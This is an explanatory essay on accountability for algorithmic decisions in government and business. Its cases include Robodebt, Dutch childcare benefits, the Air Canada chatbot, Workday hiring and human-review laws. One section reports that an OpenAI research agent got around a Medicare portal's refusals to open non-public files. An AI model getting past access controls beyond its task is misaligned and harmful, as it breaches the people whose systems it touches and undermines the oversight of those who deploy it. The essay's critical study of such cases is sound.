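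In 2002, Bovens and Zouridis recommended hardship clauses, independent supervision of government IT and public access to the rules in the software. The Netherlands began to adopt versions of all three about two decades later. The algorithm register is weaker than their proposal to let citizens inspect the decision trees themselves, because an agency can describe a model accurately without enabling a parent to work out why she was selected.

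### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used much simpler software. It compared the fortnightly earnings people reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not supply other evidence, the system divided the annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the result.

Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half she earns nothing and correctly receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Her annual income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 a fortnight, the system calculates that she was entitled to only $100 a fortnight. It bills her $400 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,200 in total, although she owes nothing.

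Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Royal Commission into robodebt, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging assumed stable earnings throughout the year, which students and people without standard full-time jobs often don't have. He also found averaging completely inconsistent with the social security policies that governments had developed since the 1980s.

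Before Robodebt, staff investigated income mismatches themselves and could ask an employer for pay records. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. The new system sent up to 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to find their old payslips. Staff could correct a debt if the recipient produced payslips, but they could not change the formula. The first version of the letter did not give the compliance team's phone number.

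Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the Robodebt scheme began, that income averaging did not fit the law. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA, public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, yet the government persisted until November 2019. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

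Several bodies examined the Robodebt scheme and could have stopped it, but did not. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme survived several inquiries by oversight agencies and numerous tribunal decisions against averaging. The tribunal did not publish those decisions and the department did not appeal against them, so each one cancelled one person's debt but left the method in place. The Ombudsman's 2017 report did not settle whether the scheme was lawful. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a 2023 post on the law blog barnoldlaw, describes the Commission's comments on the offices of the Ombudsman and the information commissioner as damning.

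In November 2019 the government conceded a court case brought by Deanna Amato, a former student, and stopped relying on averaging alone. It later agreed to refund or cancel the debts, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. In 2024 an official investigation found that 12 public servants had breached their code of conduct a total of 97 times.

The Royal Commission's July 2023 report made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions (IDM, *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*). The government accepted 56, some only in principle. In 2024 it replaced the tribunal, revived a council that looks for systemic problems in administrative decisions, and began consulting on the legal framework. From 10 December 2026, organisations under Australia's privacy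 law, including federal agencies, must disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in automated decisions that significantly affect people. A recipient can learn from such a policy that software was involved, but she could not have learned from it that the Robodebt method was illegal.

### What the software caused

One way to separate the software's part from the law's is to imagine each agency applying the same rules by hand.

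| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| What law and policy contributed | Repayment of the full allowance; pressure to be tough on fraud; investigations of whole groups | A method with no legal basis; pressure to recover money |
| What software contributed | Selected families for checks, partly by nationality, without giving reasons | Applied the method on a huge scale and replaced checks by staff |
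| The same rules applied by hand | Different families, with equally ruinous bills | Unlawful debts, but far fewer of them |

Staff handling 20,000 cases a year would have dealt with about 90,000 in the four and a half years that Robodebt ran. If they had kept asking employers, they would also have noticed sooner that many people didn't owe the money. IDM reports that the Commission called removing the human element "a key factor in the harm it did". But having an official approve each debt would not have prevented that harm if the official also had to use averaging.

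The software's contribution is harder to measure in the Dutch case, because nobody knows which families staff would have picked without it. Amending the model would have made the selection fairer, but a family it still selected would have faced the same bill. Changing the repayment rule was the reform that mattered most to that family.

### Child protection in Pittsburgh

Algorithmic support can also improve decisions in which an official keeps real discretion. Since 2016, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a tool that helps hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. It scores each report from 1 to 20 based on county records. The worker also hears the allegation itself, which the score does not take into account. For the highest scores, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

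For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. A 2020 study of this period by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed approval. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study lacked this ability. Cheng and colleagues found in 2022 that the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points.

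These results show that the workers improved on the tool, but they don't prove that having the tool led to better decisions. In a randomised trial in another American county, Grimon and Mills found that fewer children went to hospital with injuries when the teams who screened reports could see a similar score. Critics of the Allegheny tool object that it draws on records of public services, which poor families use more, and so has more data on them than on families who pay for private help. Workers cannot correct this imbalance by overriding individual scores.

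### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Reuters (2025) reported that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, and Rama said this would make them "100% free of corruption". The system started that January as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal. It runs on technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and has no ministry, staff or budget of its own.

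A year later Diella was not awarding tenders. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development, with the technical specifications only just written. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement by the following autumn, apparently 2027.

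Diella helps people use the portal. 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reproduces a video message that the government released in Diella's name in November 2026. In it, the government claims that Diella has had more than 3 million interactions and helped with over 160,000 official documents, and describes procurement as a task still ahead. Neither figure concerns decisions about who wins a contract.

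The opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the presidential decrees that mentioned the virtual minister, but the court refused on 8 October 2026. According to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026), it held that the decrees were not general rules that it could review in this way, and that the 39 lawmakers had no standing to bring a dispute over powers.

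The court's reasons, published on 9 November, go further than the result required. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court found that Diella is a data-processing tool without legal personality and that the decrees did not make it a minister. It also found that technology cannot create, transfer or replace public powers, and that responsibility always stays with the official or body to whom the law gave the power. The court wants such systems to have a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to be suspended. One judge agreed with the result but thought the court should have stopped at the first ground. Two others, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

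The ruling settles formal authority, but real authority will depend on the specifications. Suppose two firms bid for a road, one at €1 million with a quality score of 70 and the other at €1.2 million with a quality score of 90. If the system gives the cheaper bid 100 points for price and the other 83, and price counts for 70 per cent of the total, the first firm wins by 91 points to 85. If price counts for 40 per cent, the second wins by 87 to 82. The software would apply either weighting without favouritism, so whoever chose the weighting would have decided which firm won.

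AKSHI, the state agency that developed and runs Diella, is the institution closest to those choices, and prosecutors allege that senior people there rigged tenders for a criminal group. In August 2026, bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reported that prosecutors had charged the director and her deputy but had not yet indicted anyone, and that the contracts under suspicion did not include Diella's development.

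In November 2026 Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, which would handle a range of procurement processes alongside Diella. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* quotes him as saying that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand. Such checks would catch a miscalculated score, but they would help less against a specification written to suit one firm, an old form of procurement fraud that doesn't depend on software.

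### Drafting and reviewing laws

Legislators also use AI, though mostly as an assistant. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, later revealed that ChatGPT had written it. His colleagues kept their formal authority because they had read the ordinance and voted for it. They could judge the text without knowing how it was drafted, whereas a caseworker can't judge a fraud score without knowing how it was produced.

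Larger projects use AI to select which rules to change as well as to write them. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced an office that would use AI to track the effects of laws and suggest changes, and expected lawmaking to become up to 70 per cent faster. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that the US government's cost-cutting team had built a tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations and propose half of them for removal. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft new rules. *Албания подготвя национална програма за изкуствен интелект*, a Bulgarian news report from September 2026, says that Rama reported that trials of AI in Albania's administration had begun with its legal departments. He did not say that the systems were drafting laws.

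The number of texts a lawyer has to review matters more here than who wrote the first draft. She can check one draft rule against the statute. With a list of 1,000 rules to repeal, she is in the same position as a caseworker with a sorted queue, and may have time to read only the tool's reasons for including each rule.

Summaries raise a similar problem. In 2025 the British government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and reported that it found nearly the same themes as officials did. That is encouraging evidence that the tool can identify common opinions. But a consultation is also meant to bring out the one response that points to something nobody had considered, and a match on the main themes is weak evidence that the tool would find it.

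### The dispute over legitimacy

The democratic objection to algorithmic decisions starts from the chain of accountability. Voters can remove a government, a minister can discipline an official, and a claimant can ask the official to explain a decision. Software holds no office that it could lose, and it cannot answer for its designers' choices. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) argue in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* that algorithms are themselves institutions, because they set rules for how people interact and influence who gets what. On that view, an agency that changes its scoring software changes the rules without the procedure this normally requires. Ji (2026) adds in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that AI systems help define what a decision is about, for instance when an agency treats a person's need as a predicted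 cost.

The objection also concerns individual justice. Bovens and Zouridis point out that a rigid system can be arbitrary too, because it ignores circumstances that any reasonable official would consider. They think the law is legitimate partly because people can argue that a rule should not apply in their own case.

Defenders of algorithmic decisions reply that officials were never very democratic either. Nobody voted to give girls smaller grants, and a student had little hope of finding out that their official disliked cars. Software treats identical files identically. An auditor can run the same 1,000 claims through an old and a new version and list every outcome that changes. Repeating claims would be a less reliable test of a caseworker, who would remember some of them and be tired for others.

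Both failures complicate this reply. Robodebt was consistent, and anyone with a payslip and a calculator could show what was wrong with its simple formula. Critics did so within months of the national launch, but the scheme ran for about three more years because the people who could stop it did not. The Dutch model could have been audited more thoroughly than any group of officials, but for years no one outside the authority had the access to do it. Software makes audits easier, but someone with the power and the will still has to act on the results.

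Much of the disagreement also depends on where the rule came from. If parliament sets a speed limit and a fixed fine, a camera that applies them takes little power away from voters. When a model learns from old cases that foreign nationality predicts errors, it introduces a criterion that no legislature chose. The objection is therefore stronger against learned scores than against programmed rules, unless the programmers have interpreted the law in their own way, as with the grants agency's travel expenses.

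Almeida and colleagues propose that people define and record the objectives of AI agents, so that responsibility stays traceable, and that people lead the audits. They accept that manual checks and periodic reviews cannot keep pace, but resist the common suggestion that only more software can supervise software. They don't say how many people this would take. Recording objectives takes less work than auditing and would help with cases like Diella's, where the reasons for a weighting may matter more than any single score.

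Citizens seem to care about who makes the final decision. In a 2020 online experiment with 572 people, Starke and Lünich asked how legitimate EU decisions would be if politicians made them alone, if an AI system did, or if the two worked together. Respondents tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. They rated the joint arrangement as highly as politicians alone for its process and its results, but thought politicians alone gave citizens more of a say. The respondents were judging a description, though, and could not tell whether the politicians in the joint arrangement would do more than approve what the AI system proposed.

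## Who answers when a joint decision causes harm?

Voters can punish a minister for a bad decision whether she made it herself or approved what software proposed. Moral blame and legal liability usually depend more on what a person knew and could have done. Someone who shares a decision with a learning system may have known little and had few ways to change the result.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), concluded that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. The argument has four steps:

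1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and had a real choice about what to do.
2. The makers and operators of ordinary machines have this control, because they can find out in advance how the machine will behave.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour with experience, so its maker and operator cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do.
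4. Neither of them can therefore fairly be held responsible for what it does.

Society then has to either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, where harm occurs but no one had enough control to be fairly held responsible.

Suppose the benefits office's fraud software keeps learning from new cases and starts to flag people who have moved house twice in a year. It flags a woman who fled a violent partner, and she loses her rent money. The supplier never wrote that rule, the agency never asked for it, and the caseworker saw only a high score.

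One reply is that the agency chose to deploy the software knowing that it would sometimes learn bad rules, even though it could not have predicted this particular one. Similarly, a dog's owner can't predict whom it will bite but can still be at fault for letting it run loose. This reply is strongest when the agency did little testing. If it tested thoroughly, watched for sudden changes and still missed this one, blaming it seems harsh, and the loss looks more like an accident.

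Another reply is that people can share responsibility or assign it in advance. Before the software handles its first claim, the agency could name an official who must explain the software's errors, correct them and pay compensation. She can have these duties even if she did not foresee the errors. Matthias's first step is about blame, and it is much less convincing as a condition for owing someone an explanation or money. But naming an official doesn't make her blameworthy for errors she could not have prevented.

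The gap in responsibility may also be a matter of degree. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarises Matthias as arguing that the less people can control a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. On that reading, designers can narrow the gap by giving people more control.

### Two conditions for meaningful human control

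*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out what such control would require. It deals mainly with autonomous weapons, where governments had argued for "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant.

Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it. A fraud score that rises after a house move, whatever the reason, fails this condition if the office would not want to penalise people for fleeing violence. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

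Neither condition requires a person to take part in each decision. A speed camera that fines drivers automatically could meet both if it measures speed accurately and an official understands and answers for it. A system in which a caseworker approves every refusal may still fail both. The Dutch officials who checked childcare claims without knowing why the model had picked them could not have satisfied the tracing condition on their own.

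The tracking and tracing conditions are easier to state than to apply. The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count when they conflict, for example when an office wants to save money and a claimant wants someone to hear her reasons. The tracing condition doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. Both are more useful for finding where control is missing than for certifying that a system has it.

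### The pilots of Air France 447

People may still blame someone for harm when nobody had much control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone, as summarised by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnographic research, protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

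Elish's clearest example in Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The plane was cruising on autopilot when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and in a storm. One of them kept raising the nose until the wings lost lift, and the plane hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

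The pilots made serious mistakes, but the system made them harder to correct. At very low speeds the flight computer treated its readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, the right response, the readings became valid and the alarm returned. Work in Progress' *The limits of almost totally safe systems* (2017) attributes the disaster to the interaction between pilots and technology, which turned a fairly harmless problem into a catastrophe.

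Elish's point is about how people assign blame, so it doesn't depend on the pilots being innocent. The pilots also didn't take all the blame, since French authorities put Air France and Airbus on trial for manslaughter in 2022. Still, the caseworker whose name is on the refusal letter is in a similar position to the pilots, because hers is the only name the claimant knows, even though her measured causal share may be small.

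### Air Canada's chatbot

In the best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake, Air Canada had to pay a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. According to another page on the site, customers could not apply after travelling, and the airline refused to pay Moffatt the discount.

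Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

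Air Canada said that it would comply, which ended the case. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning avoids Matthias's problem. The tribunal could decide that the airline should have checked the chatbot's answer without knowing why it was wrong or whether anyone could have predicted the error. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the answer, without which the claim would have been harder to prove.

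### When the vendor acts as the employer's agent

Responsibility is less clear when one company supplies the software and another uses it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software. The Financial Express article "Job application rejected at 1:30 AM" reports that every application failed, some within minutes and in the middle of the night. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers.

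American discrimination laws treat an employer's agent as an employer. Mobley argues that the employers delegated applicant screening to Workday, which made it their agent. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed this claim to continue but rejected his claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally. She distinguished software that only applies an employer's criteria from software that takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. An employer that tells its software to reject anyone without a nursing licence has made that choice itself, but if the software ranks 500 nurses by a learned score, the employer has handed over much of its authority to choose.

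Workday denies that its tools make hiring decisions. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, the company says that the tools consider only job qualifications and that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". That may be formally correct, but an employer that never opens the lowest-ranked applications has little control over them.

On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of an expanded version of the case. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she allowed claims under California's discrimination law and the federal disability law to proceed. One claim concerns "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, which may reflect an illness. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

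Many of the applicants neither live in California nor applied for jobs there. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, from the law firm Duane Morris, explains that the court accepted, at this stage, the allegation that Workday designed and ran the screening from its California headquarters. A vendor might therefore be liable under its home state's law for rejections across the country. No court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminated.

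### Europe's two directives

The EU has made it easier to sue software makers, though only for certain kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

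An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the company refuses. The court may also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers can be liable for faults that arise after sale through updates or learning that they still control.

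Contrary to Matthias's conclusion, the directive's recitals state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This liability is a duty to pay compensation, and it doesn't imply that the manufacturer deserves blame.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination. A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software could therefore claim under it, but Moffatt, Mobley and the woman who lost her rent money could not.

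A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped some of the people whom the first leaves out. The European Commission introduced it in September 2022 to cover claims based on fault. In certain cases, if a claimant showed that a company had breached its duty of care, a court could have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. People harmed by a careless deployer must rely mainly on each country's ordinary liability laws.

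### An OpenAI agent on a Medicare portal

Agents can also cause harm by doing things nobody asked them to do. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent opened non-public files on a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the portal had refused the agent's requests and the agent had found a way around the refusals.

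OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and ministers described the effects as minor.

In November, the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show how slowly the news travelled. The table follows the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Other reports date the breach to 18 June, the date in the United States at the time.

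| Date in Australia | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI reviews billions of past agent runs and records the breach | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | Nobody at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff make their daily check of the inbox | The agency's cybersecurity team |
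| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness in the portal | The agency's cybersecurity specialists |
| Nine days after the email | The news reaches central government | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute, among others |

OpenAI's email came 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after the company's security team knew about it. OpenAI could argue that it didn't foresee what its agent would do in June, but its staff decided when and how to tell Australia, so there is no responsibility gap for the notification.

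The email described the matter as a "security vulnerability" in the portal, which may help explain why the agency initially handled it as a routine tip. The government's early account was also incomplete. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent's contact with other official sites appeared entirely normal, but the later timeline shows that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

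At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and accepted responsibility on the company's behalf. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). Kwon told the committee that the breach should not have happened. He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted more facts, and that staff had thought of it "as a technical situation" (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

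The apology has not led to a penalty. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary on the aggregator HeadTopics, reports that federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. In November reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly.

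His government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it ordered after the breach. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that AI companies would have to disclose misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, which they now do at their own discretion. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which the government has so far agreed only to consider. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) explains that it would apply to a company that did not take reasonable steps to prevent its model's harmful conduct. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company intended or predicted the particular act, so the offence would cover the kind of case that Matthias thought traditional ideas could not.

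### Who could have prevented the harm?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. By that standard, no single party should always pay for the mistakes of an algorithmic system.

| Who pays | What they can do to prevent harm | Where the rule works badly |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Check the output, give careful instructions, refuse to act on it | She has two minutes per case or can't see the evidence |
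| The deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use | Choose and test the system, set cut-offs, pay for review | The fault lies inside a purchased model that it can't inspect |
| The developer | Change the model, limit what an agent can reach, correct every customer's copy | The deployer ignored warnings or used the system for something else |

In Moffatt's case, the company that deployed the chatbot was the obvious one to hold responsible, because it could check the chatbot's answers with far less work than its customers could. If 10,000 customers each spent ten minutes comparing those answers with the rest of the website, they would spend about 1,670 hours in total. One employee could check the answers to the 50 most common questions in a day or two.

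Mobley's case gives more reason to hold the vendor liable, because each employer saw only its own rejections while Workday was better placed to compare results across employers. Employers could still share the fault, for instance if they chose settings that excluded people with career gaps. In the Medicare case, by contrast, OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user. Services Australia could have moved the statistics off an ageing portal sooner, and its minister has since asked for the move, but only OpenAI could have stopped its agent.

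Contracts can change who pays for the harm. A vendor with more bargaining power than its customers may make them reimburse it for lawsuits, even if it was better placed to prevent the harm. Under the EU's product liability rules, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, but companies can still divide the cost among themselves.

Liability can also change whether review is worth paying for. The benefits office that ended routine review after its software improved had counted only its own losses from each error. If it also had to compensate the families, the manager would have a reason to keep the review, but at the costs in that example, only if at least two-thirds of the families recovered their losses. If fewer did, the office would save money by ending review and paying the claims.

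So the effect of these rules depends on whether injured people find out what happened. Mobley became suspicious because a rejection arrived at 1.30 in the morning, and Services Australia learned of the breach from the company that caused it. The woman who lost her rent money has a letter with a caseworker's name on it, and may never learn that the software flagged her for moving house.

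## Does a legal duty of human review give control back to people?

Compensation comes after the harm, and only to people who find out what happened. Lawmakers have also tried to prevent harm by requiring a person to take part in a decision before it takes effect, or to review it if someone objects. A caseworker had already signed the letter to the woman who lost her rent money, so the effect of such a law on her case depends on what it counts as human involvement.

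### A score that counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it and includes safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. A benefits office would normally need the legal exception.

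The word "solely" seemed to let an organisation avoid the rule by paying someone to click "approve". European data protection authorities responded in 2018 with guidance that human oversight must be more than a token gesture. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. If the court had accepted this, nobody would have owed her an explanation, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender did not know how the score worked.

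The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" where the score was too low. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it. A credit agency in SCHUFA's position must therefore qualify for one of the article's three exceptions and give people meaningful information about the logic behind their scores.

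This comes close to a legal test of real authority, because the court looked at how the score affected the outcome, not at who signed the refusal. But the court set no threshold. It found "almost all cases" sufficient, and nobody knows whether 80 per cent would be. The court was also concerned about a gap that arose because one company produced the score and another made the decision. When a single agency does both, it cannot blame anyone else for the missing explanation, and a dispute is more likely to be about whether its staff do more than approve the score.

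### Changes in Britain and the EU

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version. Since February 2026, organisations there may generally make significant decisions without human involvement, provided they tell the people affected about the decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

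The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, or the automated evaluation of a person from her data. Ministers can add detail through regulations. Britain now has a clearer test than the EU, with milder consequences for decisions that fail it.

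The EU has not amended Article 22, though it may. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, as part of a wider package of changes to digital law. National governments agreed their negotiating position on the package in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament can begin only once its members agree their own position, according to the Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. On 10 November the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) still described the GDPR changes as a proposal.

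### What the AI Act asks of designers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. For remote face recognition, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

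These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a separate law, which the Council adopted on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits, credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Until then there will be no enforcement record of what regulators accept as effective oversight.

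*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) lists Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among the American states building frameworks for public agencies that include inventories of AI systems, impact assessments and human review. California's privacy regulations, which cover businesses and take effect for automated decisions in January 2027, contain one of the more precise definitions of human involvement. A person's involvement counts only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business that meets this definition does not have to notify people or offer them a way to opt out, so it has a reason to make its reviewers look qualified on paper.

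### Four tests of one caseworker

The caseworker who follows the flag closely refuses 95 per cent of flagged claims and 1 per cent of the others. The four laws set different criteria for assessing her role. California's regulations would not cover a benefits office, but their definition is still a useful test.

| Law | Question about her role | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 after the SCHUFA ruling | Does the refusal draw strongly on the flag? | Probably, in which case the office needs a law that authorises automated decisions |
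| Britain's 2025 Act | Is her involvement meaningful, given how far the refusal rests on profiling? | Doubtful; if it isn't, the office can usually continue but must offer human intervention |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Can she understand, question and reverse the score? | Depends on her screen and training, whatever her refusal rate |
| California's regulations | Does she weigh the score with other information, and can she change the result? | Yes if she studies each file, no if she reads only the score |

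The 95 per cent figure is a warning sign under the first two tests but cannot settle either, because a careful colleague who never sees the flag may refuse just as many of those claims. To tell the two apart, a court would need to know how long each of them has a file open, which documents she reads, and whether she ever telephones the claimant before refusing.

Some guidance nonetheless treats frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. If a regulator enforced this by requiring staff to reject at least one flag in ten, the caseworker would have to grant 20 of her 200 flagged claims instead of 10, and she could pick the extra ten at random.

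### Green's case against oversight rules

Even a caseworker who passes all four tests may fail to protect anyone. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, court rulings and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials must keep discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. These policies rarely cited evidence that people can provide the oversight required.

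Green's first argument is that people mostly can't provide the oversight the law expects of them. A ban on solely automated decisions does not affect most of the controversial systems, because an official already makes the final decision. When officials have discretion, they often use it badly, as many bail judges do. Police in London testing live face recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they actually were. Explanations do not reliably help, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

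Part of the problem is that an agency adopts a risk score because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to find the score's mistakes. Green points out that judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one's own.

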